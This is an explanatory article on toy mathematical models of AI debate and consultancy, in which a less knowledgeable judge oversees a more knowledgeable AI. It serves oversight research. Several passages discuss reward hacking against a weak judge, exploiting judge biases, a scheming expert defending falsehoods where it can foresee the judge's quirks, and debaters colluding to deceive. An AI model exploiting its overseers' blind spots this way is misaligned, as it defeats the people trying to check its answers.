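# Toy models of debate and consultancy with a judge who knows less than the AI

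## The problem of judging an AI that knows more than you do

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting answers from an AI system that knows more than the person checking the answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, while in a consultancy, one system argues for one answer. A judge who knows less, either a human or a weaker AI model, then decides what to believe. Both procedures belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisors to check unaided. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound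 truthful, whether or not it is. Toy models of debate and consultancy are simple mathematical models, sometimes simulations, that researchers use to work out when a less knowledgeable judge would reach the truth.

In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare judging an AI that knows more than you do to hiring a physicist. A layperson who pays the physicist according to how good the answers look will encourage lazy and wrong ones. One of their test questions shows how this can happen. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? The physicist can defend "stays the same" by explaining that a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the melted ice weighs the same as the cube, so it fills the space the cube took up below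 the surface. The physicist can also defend "falls" by saying that the bubble takes up room under the water, and when the ice melts, the air escapes and the water sinks to fill the gap. The first argument is correct, because the air weighs almost nothing, but a layperson who has forgotten school physics may still prefer the second.

In the toy models, the layperson is the judge, whom the procedure's designers trust but who cannot settle the question alone. The physicist is the expert, who knows the answer and may have some reason to hide it. The judge cannot test the answer directly and has only the expert's arguments to go on.

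### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Three procedures, or protocols, recur in the models. They differ in who picks the side an expert defends and in what happens to the judge's opinion afterwards.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the side | The designer gives two experts opposite answers | A coin toss | The expert |
| What the judge sees | Arguments for both answers | Arguments for one answer | Arguments for one answer |
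| What training rewards | Winning the judge's verdict | The judge's belief in the assigned answer | The judge's belief in the chosen answer |
| Final answer | The answer that the judge finds more convincing | The assigned answer if the judge accepts it, otherwise the other one | The answer that the trained expert chooses |

In a debate on the ice cube, one expert has to defend "stays the same" and another, usually a second copy of the same AI system, has to defend "falls". They write their arguments, read each other's and reply for a set number of rounds, and then the judge picks a winner. One expert's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The reward can also be split between them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026; RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater), one player solves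 a mathematics problem, a critic attacks the solution, and a judge model votes eight times. If six votes go to the solver, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the debate procedure, lets both debaters choose their own answers, even the same one, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments assign the debaters opposite answers in advance.

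Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. A coin toss decides whether the physicist must argue for "stays the same" or for "falls". The judge may question the physicist between rounds and finally accepts or rejects the assigned answer. Because of the coin toss, the judge learns nothing from which side the consultant takes. If the judge knew that the consultant was right nine times in ten, the judge could score 90 per cent by agreeing every time, and a comparison with debate would mostly measure the consultant's honesty. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment with human judges, uses the same rule to keep the comparison with debate fair. Michael and colleagues describe the set-up as a worst-case variant of RLHF, since the designer orders the expert to mislead in half of all cases. This also makes consultancy easy to beat, which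 is why Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call it a weak baseline in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), where debate beat it on every task they tried.

In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the expert choose which answer to defend, provided that it has been trained to be as convincing as possible. During training, the expert picks a side and writes a justification, and its reward is the probability that the judge then gives to that side. For a new question, Roger takes the side that the trained expert picks, without consulting the judge. If the physicist says "stays the same", that is taken as the answer. The idea relies on the truth being easier to argue for, so that the expert earns the most reward by picking the truth.

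Other researchers use "open consultancy" to mean something slightly different. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did no training. Their open consultant defends whichever answer the same model gives when asked directly, and they score the judge's verdict on the argument. Roger commented on the forum post presenting their results, also titled *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, that he had meant people to trust the trained consultant's choice. The reply was that the judge's verdict is what matters, because it is the feedback the consultant would receive in training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also use the judge's verdict. Their AI system writes and defends its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect.

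### Answering a question and training an expert

A protocol can be used to help a judge answer a question now, or to produce a reward that trains the expert to answer later questions better. These are often treated as one job in the models and experiments, but a protocol can do one well and the other poorly.

When someone reads a language model's reply and decides whether to accept it, the situation has the structure of a consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), although no coin toss has decided which side the model argues. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debates used for the same purpose in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their human participants said which of two claims they believed, read a debate and answered again, and accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The natural measure for this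 use is how often the judge is right at the end.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method. The experts play many debates and are rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. After training, nobody needs to hold a debate, because an expert can simply be asked for its opening answer. The judge's accuracy is therefore only an indirect measure of how well the method works. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested models without training them, so they call their tests a proxy and note that, under the theory of debate, supervision is expected to be accurate only after training is finished.

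A small calculation shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a judge picks the correct side in 70 per cent of debates, so that 70 per cent of the answers people get from the debates are right. Now suppose we use the verdicts to train an expert that can choose which answer to defend, while an opponent defends the other.

- If the judge's errors fall at random, then on every question the true answer wins with probability 0.7 and the false one with probability 0.3. The expert earns more by telling the truth on every single question, and after training its own answers can be right every time.
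- If the judge is always right on seven questions in ten and always wrong on the other three, and the expert can recognise the three, it earns most by telling the truth on seven and defending the falsehood on three. Its answers are right 70 per cent of the time, and more training will not improve them.

The judge is equally accurate in both cases. The arithmetic assumes that training leads the expert to maximise its expected reward, which actual training achieves only roughly.

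Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution and rejecting a right one have different effects in training, though both are simply mistakes to someone who only wants an answer. Accepting a wrong solution, they say, teaches the expert that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues saw the effect of accepting wrong solutions in the version of their experiment without a critic. The solver's reward kept rising while its solutions became less accurate and the judge, a weaker model that they kept fixed, became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the system in training finds and exploits errors in its reward.

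### Convincingness, noise and blind spots

The models represent how good an argument looks as a number called convincingness, which is the score the judge gives to an argument for one side. The scale is arbitrary. Experiments often use a probability. For example, Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's side, so a probability of 80 per cent scored −0.32 and one of 20 per cent scored −2.32.

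Correct answers may be easier to argue for than incorrect ones. The truth advantage is how much more convincing the correct side is on average. It can be zero, and the definition also allows it to be negative. Noise is the variation in convincingness that has nothing to do with truth, such as the effect of a lucky comparison, a clumsy sentence or a tired judge.

In symbols, c_c is the convincingness of the argument for the correct side and c_i that of the argument for the incorrect side, and

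c_c = m + Δ + e_c

c_i = m + e_i

Here m is the average score of an argument for the incorrect side, Δ is the truth advantage, and e_c and e_i are random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

On a ten-point scale with m = 5, Δ = 1 and σ = 2, arguments for the correct side score 6 on average and arguments for the incorrect side score 5. In the ice cube example, the correct argument happens to be clumsy (e_c = −1.5) and the incorrect one vivid (e_i = 0.8), so "stays the same" scores 5 + 1 − 1.5 = 4.5 and "falls" scores 5 + 0.8 = 5.8. A judge in a debate compares the two scores and picks the wrong answer. A judge in a consultancy has only one score and must compare it with some standard, such as 5.5, the midpoint between the two averages. By that standard, the judge would reject the physicist who defends "stays the same" and believe the one who defends "falls".

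A blind spot is a class of questions on which the judge cannot tell good arguments from bad, or on which bad arguments look better, so the truth advantage Δ within the class is zero or negative. An overall average can hide it. If Δ is 1.2 on nine-tenths of all questions and −0.8 on the remaining tenth, the average is 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, the same as in the example above. If the judge reads freshly written arguments about the same ice cube, the noise will be different each time, but a judge with a blind spot for buoyancy will keep leaning toward the wrong answer.

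Researchers have some idea of where blind spots come from. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they believe. In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge model favoured longer texts, so the critic's texts grew until it won on almost all problems, and the researchers had to impose a word limit. Carro and colleagues call it "judge hacking" when an AI system exploits such biases. Weaknesses that nobody has identified, including the expert, are harder for the toy models to deal with.

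A single score per argument also leaves out the effect of replies, which advocates of debate expect to provide most of the benefit. An argument counts as equally convincing whether it stands alone or next to a reply that refutes it.

### The premise of 2018 and the models that followed

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge would now side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which wins the judge back unless Bob can say that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed these considerations alone but can follow each one when a debater raises it, and if one debater hides a flaw, the other has a strong incentive to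 reveal it. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, where an equilibrium is a state in which neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone.

They call the claim an empirical one that has to be settled separately for each setting. In early tests, Barnes and colleagues found that informal debates on physics questions did not work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Moves like this let the dishonest debater avoid committing to a clear position, and judges lost track of which objections had not been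 answered.

A strict reading of the premise is that c_c exceeds c_i on every question once both experts have made their best replies. A looser reading requires only that Δ be positive on average. Noise and blind spots can each make the strict reading false while the looser one remains true. The theoretical part of the 2018 paper largely rules out noise and blind spots, because it replaces the human judge with an algorithm that always returns the same verdict on the same transcript.

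Later models include some of the difficulty that earlier ones left out. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) formalizes the debate proposal as a game and studies, among other things, a judge who can take in only a limited number of facts. Roger's 2024 post presents one model with noisy convincingness and another in which the judge has a weakness the expert doesn't know about. He uses them to argue that open consultancy can sometimes do better than debate.

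None of these models is meant to describe a real debate in full. Kovařík and Carey present theirs as a simple setting for investigating some aspects of debate, not all of them. Such a model is useful because it isolates one cause. Human judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues found the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies, but several things differed between the two conditions. In a debate the judges read a case for each answer, the experts could attack each other's evidence, and each expert had half as much space as a consultant. The ten-point gap does not show how much each of these differences contributed. In a toy model one can add the second argument while ruling out any reply to the first, keep the noise the same, and calculate the effect of that change alone. The result then holds for any judge who meets the stated assumptions. An experiment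 is still needed to find out whether a particular human or AI judge meets them, and how large Δ and σ are for that judge.

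## How noise in what looks convincing affects debate and consultancy

The basic version of the model assumes that the noise terms e_c and e_i follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so about 68 per cent of arguments score within σ of their average and about 95 per cent within 2σ. It also assumes that the noise on one side is independent of the noise on the other, that neither expert replies to the other, and that each submits the first argument it writes, not the best of many.

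Since the scale is arbitrary, only the ratio Δ/σ affects the results. In the ice cube example, with Δ = 1 and σ = 2, the ratio is 0.5.

### The accuracy of each procedure

In a debate, the judge picks the correct side when c_c is greater than c_i, which happens when e_i − e_c is less than Δ. Because e_i and e_c are independent and normal, each with variance σ², their difference is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs, 2σ². Its standard deviation is therefore σ√2, or about 1.41σ.

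The probability that a normal variable falls below a given value depends only on how many standard deviations separate that value from the average. Mathematicians write this probability as Φ(x), where x is the number of standard deviations. Φ(0) is 0.5, because half of all outcomes fall below the average, while Φ(1) is 0.841, Φ(2) is 0.977, and Φ(−1) is 1 − 0.841 = 0.159. The difference e_i − e_c has an average of zero, and Δ lies Δ/(σ√2) standard deviations above it, so

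debate accuracy = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

In a consultancy, the judge sees one score and accepts the answer if the score exceeds a threshold t. When the coin toss gives the consultant the correct side, the judge is right if c_c is above t, which has probability Φ((m + Δ − t)/σ). When it gives the consultant the incorrect side, the judge is right if c_i is below t, with probability Φ((t − m)/σ). Each case occurs half the time, so the accuracy is the average of the two probabilities. A higher threshold catches more falsehoods but also turns away more truths. The best threshold is where the two bell curves cross, halfway between the averages at t = m + Δ/2. Both probabilities are then the same, and

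consultancy accuracy = Φ(Δ / (2σ))

| Δ/σ | Debate | Consultancy with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 84.1% |

Debate is ahead of consultancy whenever the truth advantage is positive, but never by more than about 8.3 percentage points. The lead is largest when Δ/σ is about 1.67.

In this model, debate is more accurate than consultancy only because the judge gets a second score. Hearing the other side helps as much as scoring the first side again with independent noise. If the judge in a consultancy scored the same argument twice, with fresh noise each time, and averaged the results, the noise would shrink to σ/√2 and the accuracy would rise to Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), the same as in debate.

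### Signal detection theory

Psychologists have used the same two formulas for decades in signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint light or sound is present. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on sustained attention, gives the simplest version. The evidence for a signal falls on a single scale, noise makes it vary, and the observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a criterion. A hit is reporting a signal that is present, and a false alarm is reporting one that is absent. A consultancy judge has the same task. Accepting the correct answer is a hit, accepting the incorrect one is a false alarm, and the acceptance threshold is the criterion.

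Psychologists call this a yes/no task, or an A–Not A task. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) contrasts it with forced-choice designs. In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer gets two intervals or two images and says which one contains the signal. A debate has this form, because the judge knows that one of the two sides is correct.

The usual measure of how well an observer can tell signal from noise is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. In the debate model, d′ is Δ/σ. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, use the standard model for both tasks and find that an observer with d′ = 1 is right about 76 per cent of the time in a forced choice, which matches the third row of the table. They cite textbooks by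 Green and Swets and by Macmillan and Creelman for the factor of 1/√2 that converts d′ into forced-choice accuracy.

Researchers also use the formula in reverse. *Retrieval tasks differentially influence memory for object features*, a memory study, calculates d′ as √2 × z(proportion of correct forced choices), where z is the inverse of Φ. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study were right in 84 per cent of debates. Since z(0.84) is 0.994, their d′ would be 1.41 by the same calculation. The model then predicts that they would be right in Φ(0.703), or 76 per cent, of consultancies, and they were actually right in 74 per cent.

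So a second score could account for most of the ten-point gap in that experiment, even if the debaters' replies had no effect. The replies may still have helped, by offsetting any benefit that judges in consultancies got from the consultants' extra space. The calculation also assumes that the judges in consultancies used the best threshold.

### A judge who is too ready to believe

People who often find fluent explanations persuasive may accept too much. In the model, this means a threshold that is too low. If it is b standard deviations below the best value, the accuracy of a consultancy becomes

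½ [Φ(Δ/(2σ) + b) + Φ(Δ/(2σ) − b)]

With Δ = σ and b = 1, the judge accepts a correct answer with probability Φ(1.5) = 0.933 and rejects an incorrect one with probability Φ(−0.5) = 0.309. The average accuracy is 62 per cent, compared with 69 per cent at the best threshold. A threshold that is too low by half a standard deviation lowers accuracy by only two points, but one that is too low by two standard deviations lowers it to 53 per cent, close to chance. A suspicious judge, whose threshold is too high by the same amount, loses just as much accuracy. The two kinds of judge may still affect training differently, because Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer does more damage there than rejecting a right one.

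The same judge is right in 76 per cent of debates. Being easy to impress adds the same amount to both debaters' scores, so it doesn't change the verdict, which depends only on the difference between them. According to Lesmes and colleagues, most laboratories that study perception prefer forced-choice tasks to yes/no tasks for a similar reason.

Lesmes and colleagues also show that bias in a yes/no task can be measured. The difference z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) gives d′ whatever the judge's criterion. The credulous judge accepts 93.3 per cent of correct answers and 69.1 per cent of incorrect ones, so d′ is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A designer with enough questions whose answers are known could use these rates to discover that the judge can tell good arguments from bad but accepts too many of both, and could then ask the judge to be stricter. The correction carries over to new questions only if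 the judge's threshold stays the same.

Debate has a similar problem if the judge favours, say, the first speaker regardless of what is said. Lesmes and colleagues note that forced choice avoids the effects of the criterion only when the observer is neutral between the two intervals, and *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* cites a series of studies that found several kinds of bias in forced-choice experiments. Suppose that Δ = σ and the judge adds a bonus of σ to whoever speaks first. The correct side then wins with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921 if it speaks first and Φ(0) = 0.5 if it speaks second. If the speaking order is random, accuracy is 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent without the bonus. The designer can recover the lost five points by having the judge score the debate in both orders and adding up each side's scores, because each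 side then receives the bonus once.

### Noise that affects both sides

The noise on the two sides need not be independent. A difficult topic may make every argument about it look weak, and a judge in a good mood may score everything generously. If the correlation between e_c and e_i is ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and

debate accuracy = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

With ρ = 0.75 and Δ/σ = 0.5, the square root is √0.5 = 0.707 and the accuracy of debate is Φ(0.707) = 76 per cent, up from 64 per cent with independent noise. Most of the noise shifts both scores together, so it cancels when the judge compares them. The judge in a consultancy cannot tell whether a score is low because the answer is wrong or because the topic is confusing, and accuracy there stays at 60 per cent. Debate's lead is now 16 points, about twice its maximum with independent noise.

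The correlation can also be negative. The judge may have a hunch, before reading anything, that the water level falls when the ice cube melts. This hunch makes arguments for "falls" look better and arguments for "stays the same" look worse, which is the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. If all the noise came from such hunches and shifted the two scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, ρ would be −1 and the formula for debate would become Φ(Δ/(2σ)), the same as for consultancy. The second argument would then give the judge no new information, because its score could be worked out from the first. How much debate helps therefore depends on the source of the noise as well as the amount.

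Another simplification is that both sides are equally noisy. In perception experiments, noise sometimes grows with the strength of the signal. *Contrast discrimination* describes a classic detection experiment whose results did not fit the equal-noise model. The experimenters got a good fit by letting the standard deviation rise by 0.25 for each unit of average signal strength. If we apply that rule to arguments, with Δ = 1 and σ = 1 for the incorrect side, then σ = 1.25 for the correct side. The accuracy of debate falls from 76 to 73 per cent, and that of consultancy with the best threshold falls from 69 to 68 per cent.

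Consultancy can be more accurate than debate when the noise is very unequal. If σ = 4 for the correct side and everything else stays the same, debate is right 60 per cent of the time and consultancy 69 per cent. Correct arguments then range from terrible to brilliant, while incorrect ones all look moderately good, so a consultancy judge who accepts only unusually high scores will accept few incorrect arguments. A debate judge who picks the higher score doesn't use this pattern, although one who knew about it could.

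### Asking the judge again

Averaging repeated scores reduces noise. If a judge, or a panel of judges, scores each side n times with independent noise, the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n and debate accuracy becomes Φ(Δ√n/(σ√2)). Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, reaching 95 per cent requires

n = 2 × 1.645² / (Δ/σ)² = 5.41 / (Δ/σ)²

At Δ/σ = 0.5, about 22 scorings per side are enough. At Δ/σ = 0.1, where a single debate is hardly better than guessing, it takes about 541. Halving the truth advantage quadruples the number of scorings needed. At Δ/σ = 0.1, a consultancy needs about 1,082 scorings of its one argument, the same total as a debate's 541 per side. If the designer keeps only the judge's verdicts and takes a majority vote over debates at this ratio, about 850 verdicts are needed, because a vote discards how close each decision was.

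On these figures, a tiny truth advantage would be enough with sufficient repetition. This is practical with AI judges because they are cheap to run. In the training experiment of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge already voted eight times on each solution.

However, the calculation assumes that the noise is new each time. Some of it may be in the argument itself. If the physicist happened to write a clumsy defence of "stays the same", the defence will be just as clumsy at the hundredth reading. Let f be the share of the noise variance that repetition leaves unchanged. However many times the judge is asked, accuracy cannot exceed

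Φ(Δ / (σ√(2f)))

If half of the noise is in the arguments and Δ/σ = 0.5, accuracy cannot exceed Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent. The 22 scorings that should have given 95 per cent give 68.8 per cent, and thousands more would add less than half a percentage point. At Δ/σ = 0.1, the ceiling is 54 per cent.

Repeating whatever produces the noise reduces it. Asking the experts for new arguments averages out clumsy writing, and asking different judges averages out one judge's tastes. Neither helps with a mistake that all the judges make. If everyone without a physics degree finds the air bubble a compelling reason for the water level to fall, a panel of a thousand such people will give more consistent verdicts than one person but won't be right more often. AI judges may be especially prone to shared mistakes if they have learned from similar data.

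Noise can be "shared" in different ways, with different effects. Noise common to both sides of a question cancels out in a debate, which makes the debate more accurate. Noise common to all judges, if it favours one side, remains no matter how many judges are polled. Whether the expert can also foresee this noise matters a great deal in open consultancy, where the expert chooses its side, but not when a judge is just answering a question.

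### How stable the verdicts of AI judges are

Researchers at Meta measured how often AI judges contradict themselves in *Jagged Judges* (2026). They gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fourteen judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe or whether a person or an AI had written a text. They made harmless changes and counted how many verdicts changed.

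| Change | Verdicts that changed, most stable judge | Verdicts that changed, least stable judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (identical question asked again) | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Random string added to the instructions, with a request to ignore it | 2.4% | 11.8% |
| Two opposing arguments shown in the other order | 1.9% | 6.4% |

The researchers did not reword the questions, because even a small change can alter what a safety rule means. For most datasets they picked borderline items, on which judges are more likely to waver, so the rates for ordinary items are probably lower. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. They used the random string to restore some variation without making the answers worse, and they estimate that its effect is comparable to that of a moderate temperature.

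These figures suggest, on a rough calculation, that asking one of these judges the same question again would achieve little. Suppose a judge's leaning on each item has a fixed part and a part that is new at every reading, both normally distributed around the point of indecision. If r is the correlation between the leanings at two readings, the two verdicts differ with probability arccos(r)/π. For the least stable judge, whose verdicts differed 11.7 per cent of the time, r is 0.93, so the new part makes up about 7 per cent of the variance. For the most stable judge, it makes up less than 0.1 per cent. The calculation is approximate, partly because on five-point scales the researchers generally counted a change only if the score moved by at least two points.

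The fixed part includes everything the judge gets right as well as its persistent mistakes, so the result does not show how accurate the judge is, but it does limit how much noise averaging could remove. If, for illustration, 7 per cent of the noise variance in a debate with Δ/σ = 0.5 were new at each reading, averaging over unlimited readings would raise the judge's accuracy from 63.8 to 64.3 per cent.

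The order of the arguments had little effect. If a judge gave the first speaker a bonus of σ, as in the example above, 42 per cent of verdicts would depend on the order. The highest rate in the experiment was 6.4 per cent, and for five of the nine judges, swapping the arguments changed fewer verdicts than repeating an identical question did. This is encouraging for debate with these judges, although the order may affect older or weaker models more.

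Comparing different judges predicted whether a verdict would change under pressure better than repeating the question to one judge. The best predictor was how evenly the nine judges had initially split on the item. The size of the majority had an average correlation of 0.59 in absolute terms with how often verdicts changed, compared with 0.42 for one judge's consistency over repeated questions. We would expect this from the model, because a second judge has different quirks, while the same judge has mostly the same quirks when asked again. But a large majority doesn't prove that the verdict is correct, since it could also reflect a mistake that all nine models make.

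A judge whose verdicts are stable under harmless changes can still give way to pushback. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable model under such changes, altering about 2 per cent of its verdicts, but it altered 44 per cent under sustained pushback. Across all nine judges, 56 to 63 per cent of the verdict changes caused by scripted pushback were away from the correct answer, rising to 70 per cent when another AI model wrote the objections. Such pushback is poorly described as noise, because it moves the average score in a direction someone has chosen.

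### Ratings of skill in place of a truth advantage

The model so far describes one judge and one pair of experts. To predict what happens as AI systems improve, we need to know how accuracy depends on their abilities. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results from differences in skill.

They treat oversight as a game between a judge and the debaters, which the judge wins by picking the correct side. If the judge's rating is E_G and the debaters' rating is E_H, the judge wins with probability

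1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A lead of 400 points gives the judge odds of ten to one, or 91 per cent, and equal ratings give 50 per cent. The formula has the same structure as the one for debate, but the lead E_G − E_H replaces Δ and the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one. The two versions give nearly the same results over most of the range. The debate accuracies in the first table correspond to leads of 20, 99, 200 and 427 points, so a lead of 200 points is roughly equivalent to Δ/σ = 1.

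Engels and colleagues measure a model's general ability, g, by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of AI models. They assume that skill at a particular game depends on g in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model is too weak to play properly and its skill stays at a floor, E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill rises in a straight line with slope α, so it equals E₁ + α(g − g₁). Above g₂, skill stays at E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) because further ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses once both players play perfectly.

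For example, suppose the debaters have a fixed skill of 900. A judge's skill is also 900 at a general rating of 1,000 or below, rises by half a point for each rating point up to 1,400, and then levels off. A judge with a general rating of 1,000 is right 50 per cent of the time. One rated 1,200 has a 100-point lead over the debaters in skill and is right 64 per cent of the time. Judges rated 1,400 and 1,600 are both right 76 per cent of the time.

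Engels and colleagues first tested the three-stage curve on a counting game with a known winning strategy. AI models wrote programs that played the game against one another, and the results roughly followed the curve. They then ran debates with thirteen models, using twenty questions from each of four datasets. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could not see the text the questions were based on. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Two other datasets showed a similar pattern. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

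Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' line to be flat because debate is adversarial. The normal-noise model can explain this if a stronger AI argues both sides more convincingly by the same amount. Then m rises but Δ stays the same, so the judge's accuracy does not change. A single consultant that improved in this way would fool a judge who kept the same threshold.

Engels and colleagues also estimated how well weak systems could oversee much stronger ones. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate, using the number of steps that worked best. The rates for their three other games were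 between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent. In one of these games, a model had to find a backdoor that another had hidden in a computer program.

Debate's figure is much less impressive than it looks because, as Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 per cent of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. In a single debate, 51.7 per cent would correspond to a lead of only 12 points, or Δ/σ of about 0.06. The figure is also an extrapolation. The weakest and strongest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, and the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without levelling off. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is much older than the judges in *Jagged Judges*.

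A rating also combines all of a judge's mistakes into one number, so it does not distinguish random errors from blind spots. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that debaters may be better at arguing for some positions whether or not those positions are true, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, but they do not study either problem.

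## Letting the AI choose which side to defend

In debate and ordinary consultancy, the expert does not choose which side it defends, and noise in the judge's scores causes mistakes on all kinds of questions. Roger argued in a 2024 post that letting the expert choose can give better answers, even if the expert would rather deceive. He was considering an AI that may be scheming, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

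The argument depends on what training rewards. Suppose the physicist in the ice cube example wants people to believe that the water level falls. On the ten-point scale, a defence of "falls" scores 5 on average and a defence of "stays the same" scores 6, so defending "falls" gets the physicist one point less reward on average. Training strengthens behaviour that gets more reward, so over many questions it pushes the expert toward the side that is easier to defend, whatever the expert prefers. If the truth is easier to defend, the expert ends up telling the truth.

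Ordinary consultancy also works only if the truth is easier to defend. Roger adds that it needs a judge who knows how convincing a correct answer normally is. Otherwise, the judge's acceptance threshold will be wrong. Open consultancy doesn't need a good threshold. If the judge scores everything two points too high, both sides gain the same amount, so the expert still earns more by defending the truth.

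Roger points out that RLHF is already close to open consultancy. A chatbot in training chooses its own answer, and a reward model, trained to imitate human ratings, scores it. But a reward model usually scores answers on more than how convincing they are, and it may have memorised the true answers to many questions. It cannot have memorised answers that no human knows, though, and scalable oversight is meant for such questions.

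### A model in which debate fails and open consultancy succeeds

Roger's first toy model has a positive truth advantage and a great deal of noise. He makes three assumptions, which he calls somewhat unrealistic:

- The noise on the correct side is independent of the noise on the incorrect side.
- The expert cannot predict the noise.
- Putting the two arguments next to each other does not change how convincing either one is.

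Under these assumptions, debate is right about 50 per cent of the time and open consultancy is right every time.

In the notation of the earlier sections, debate accuracy is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), because the judge compares one draw from each side's bell curve. If σ is a hundred times as large as Δ, this is Φ(0.007), or 50.3 per cent. The open consultant has to choose a side before it knows how either argument will turn out, so it compares the centres of the curves. It expects a score of m + Δ for the correct side and m for the incorrect side, so it chooses the correct side on every question, however large σ is.

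Only the figure for debate assumes that the noise is independent. Debate does better if noise common to both sides cancels out, but the correlation would have to be extremely high to close the gap. At Δ/σ = 0.1, debate needs a correlation of about 0.998 to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

The expert's choice also depends on how the judge's score is converted into a reward. If both sides are equally noisy, their scores follow the same bell curve, with the correct side's shifted up by Δ, so the correct side has the higher expected reward under any rule that gives more reward for a higher score. This can fail if one side is noisier. Suppose arguments for the correct side score 6 on average with a standard deviation of 1, arguments for the incorrect side score 5 on average with a standard deviation of 4, and the expert earns a reward only for scores above 8. The correct side scores above 8 in Φ(−2)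 = 2 per cent of cases and the incorrect side in Φ(−0.75) = 23 per cent. An expert that maximises this reward will defend the incorrect side, even though the correct side scores higher on average.

### When the expert can foresee some of the noise

An AI that has seen many of a judge's verdicts will know some of the judge's tastes. It may know, for example, that this judge likes vivid pictures and that the air bubble provides one. To model this, we split the noise on each side into a part that the expert can foresee before choosing, with variance λσ², and a part that it cannot, with variance (1 − λ)σ², where λ is the predictable share.

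Write p_c and p_i for the foreseeable noise on the two sides. The expert expects a score of m + Δ + p_c for the correct side and m + p_i for the incorrect one, so it tells the truth when p_i − p_c is less than Δ. This difference has variance 2λσ², which gives

open consultancy accuracy = Φ(Δ / (σ√(2λ)))

| Predictable share λ | Δ/σ = 0.1 | Δ/σ = 0.5 | Δ/σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
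| 0.01 | 76% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 69% | 84% |
| 1 (same as one debate) | 53% | 64% | 76% |

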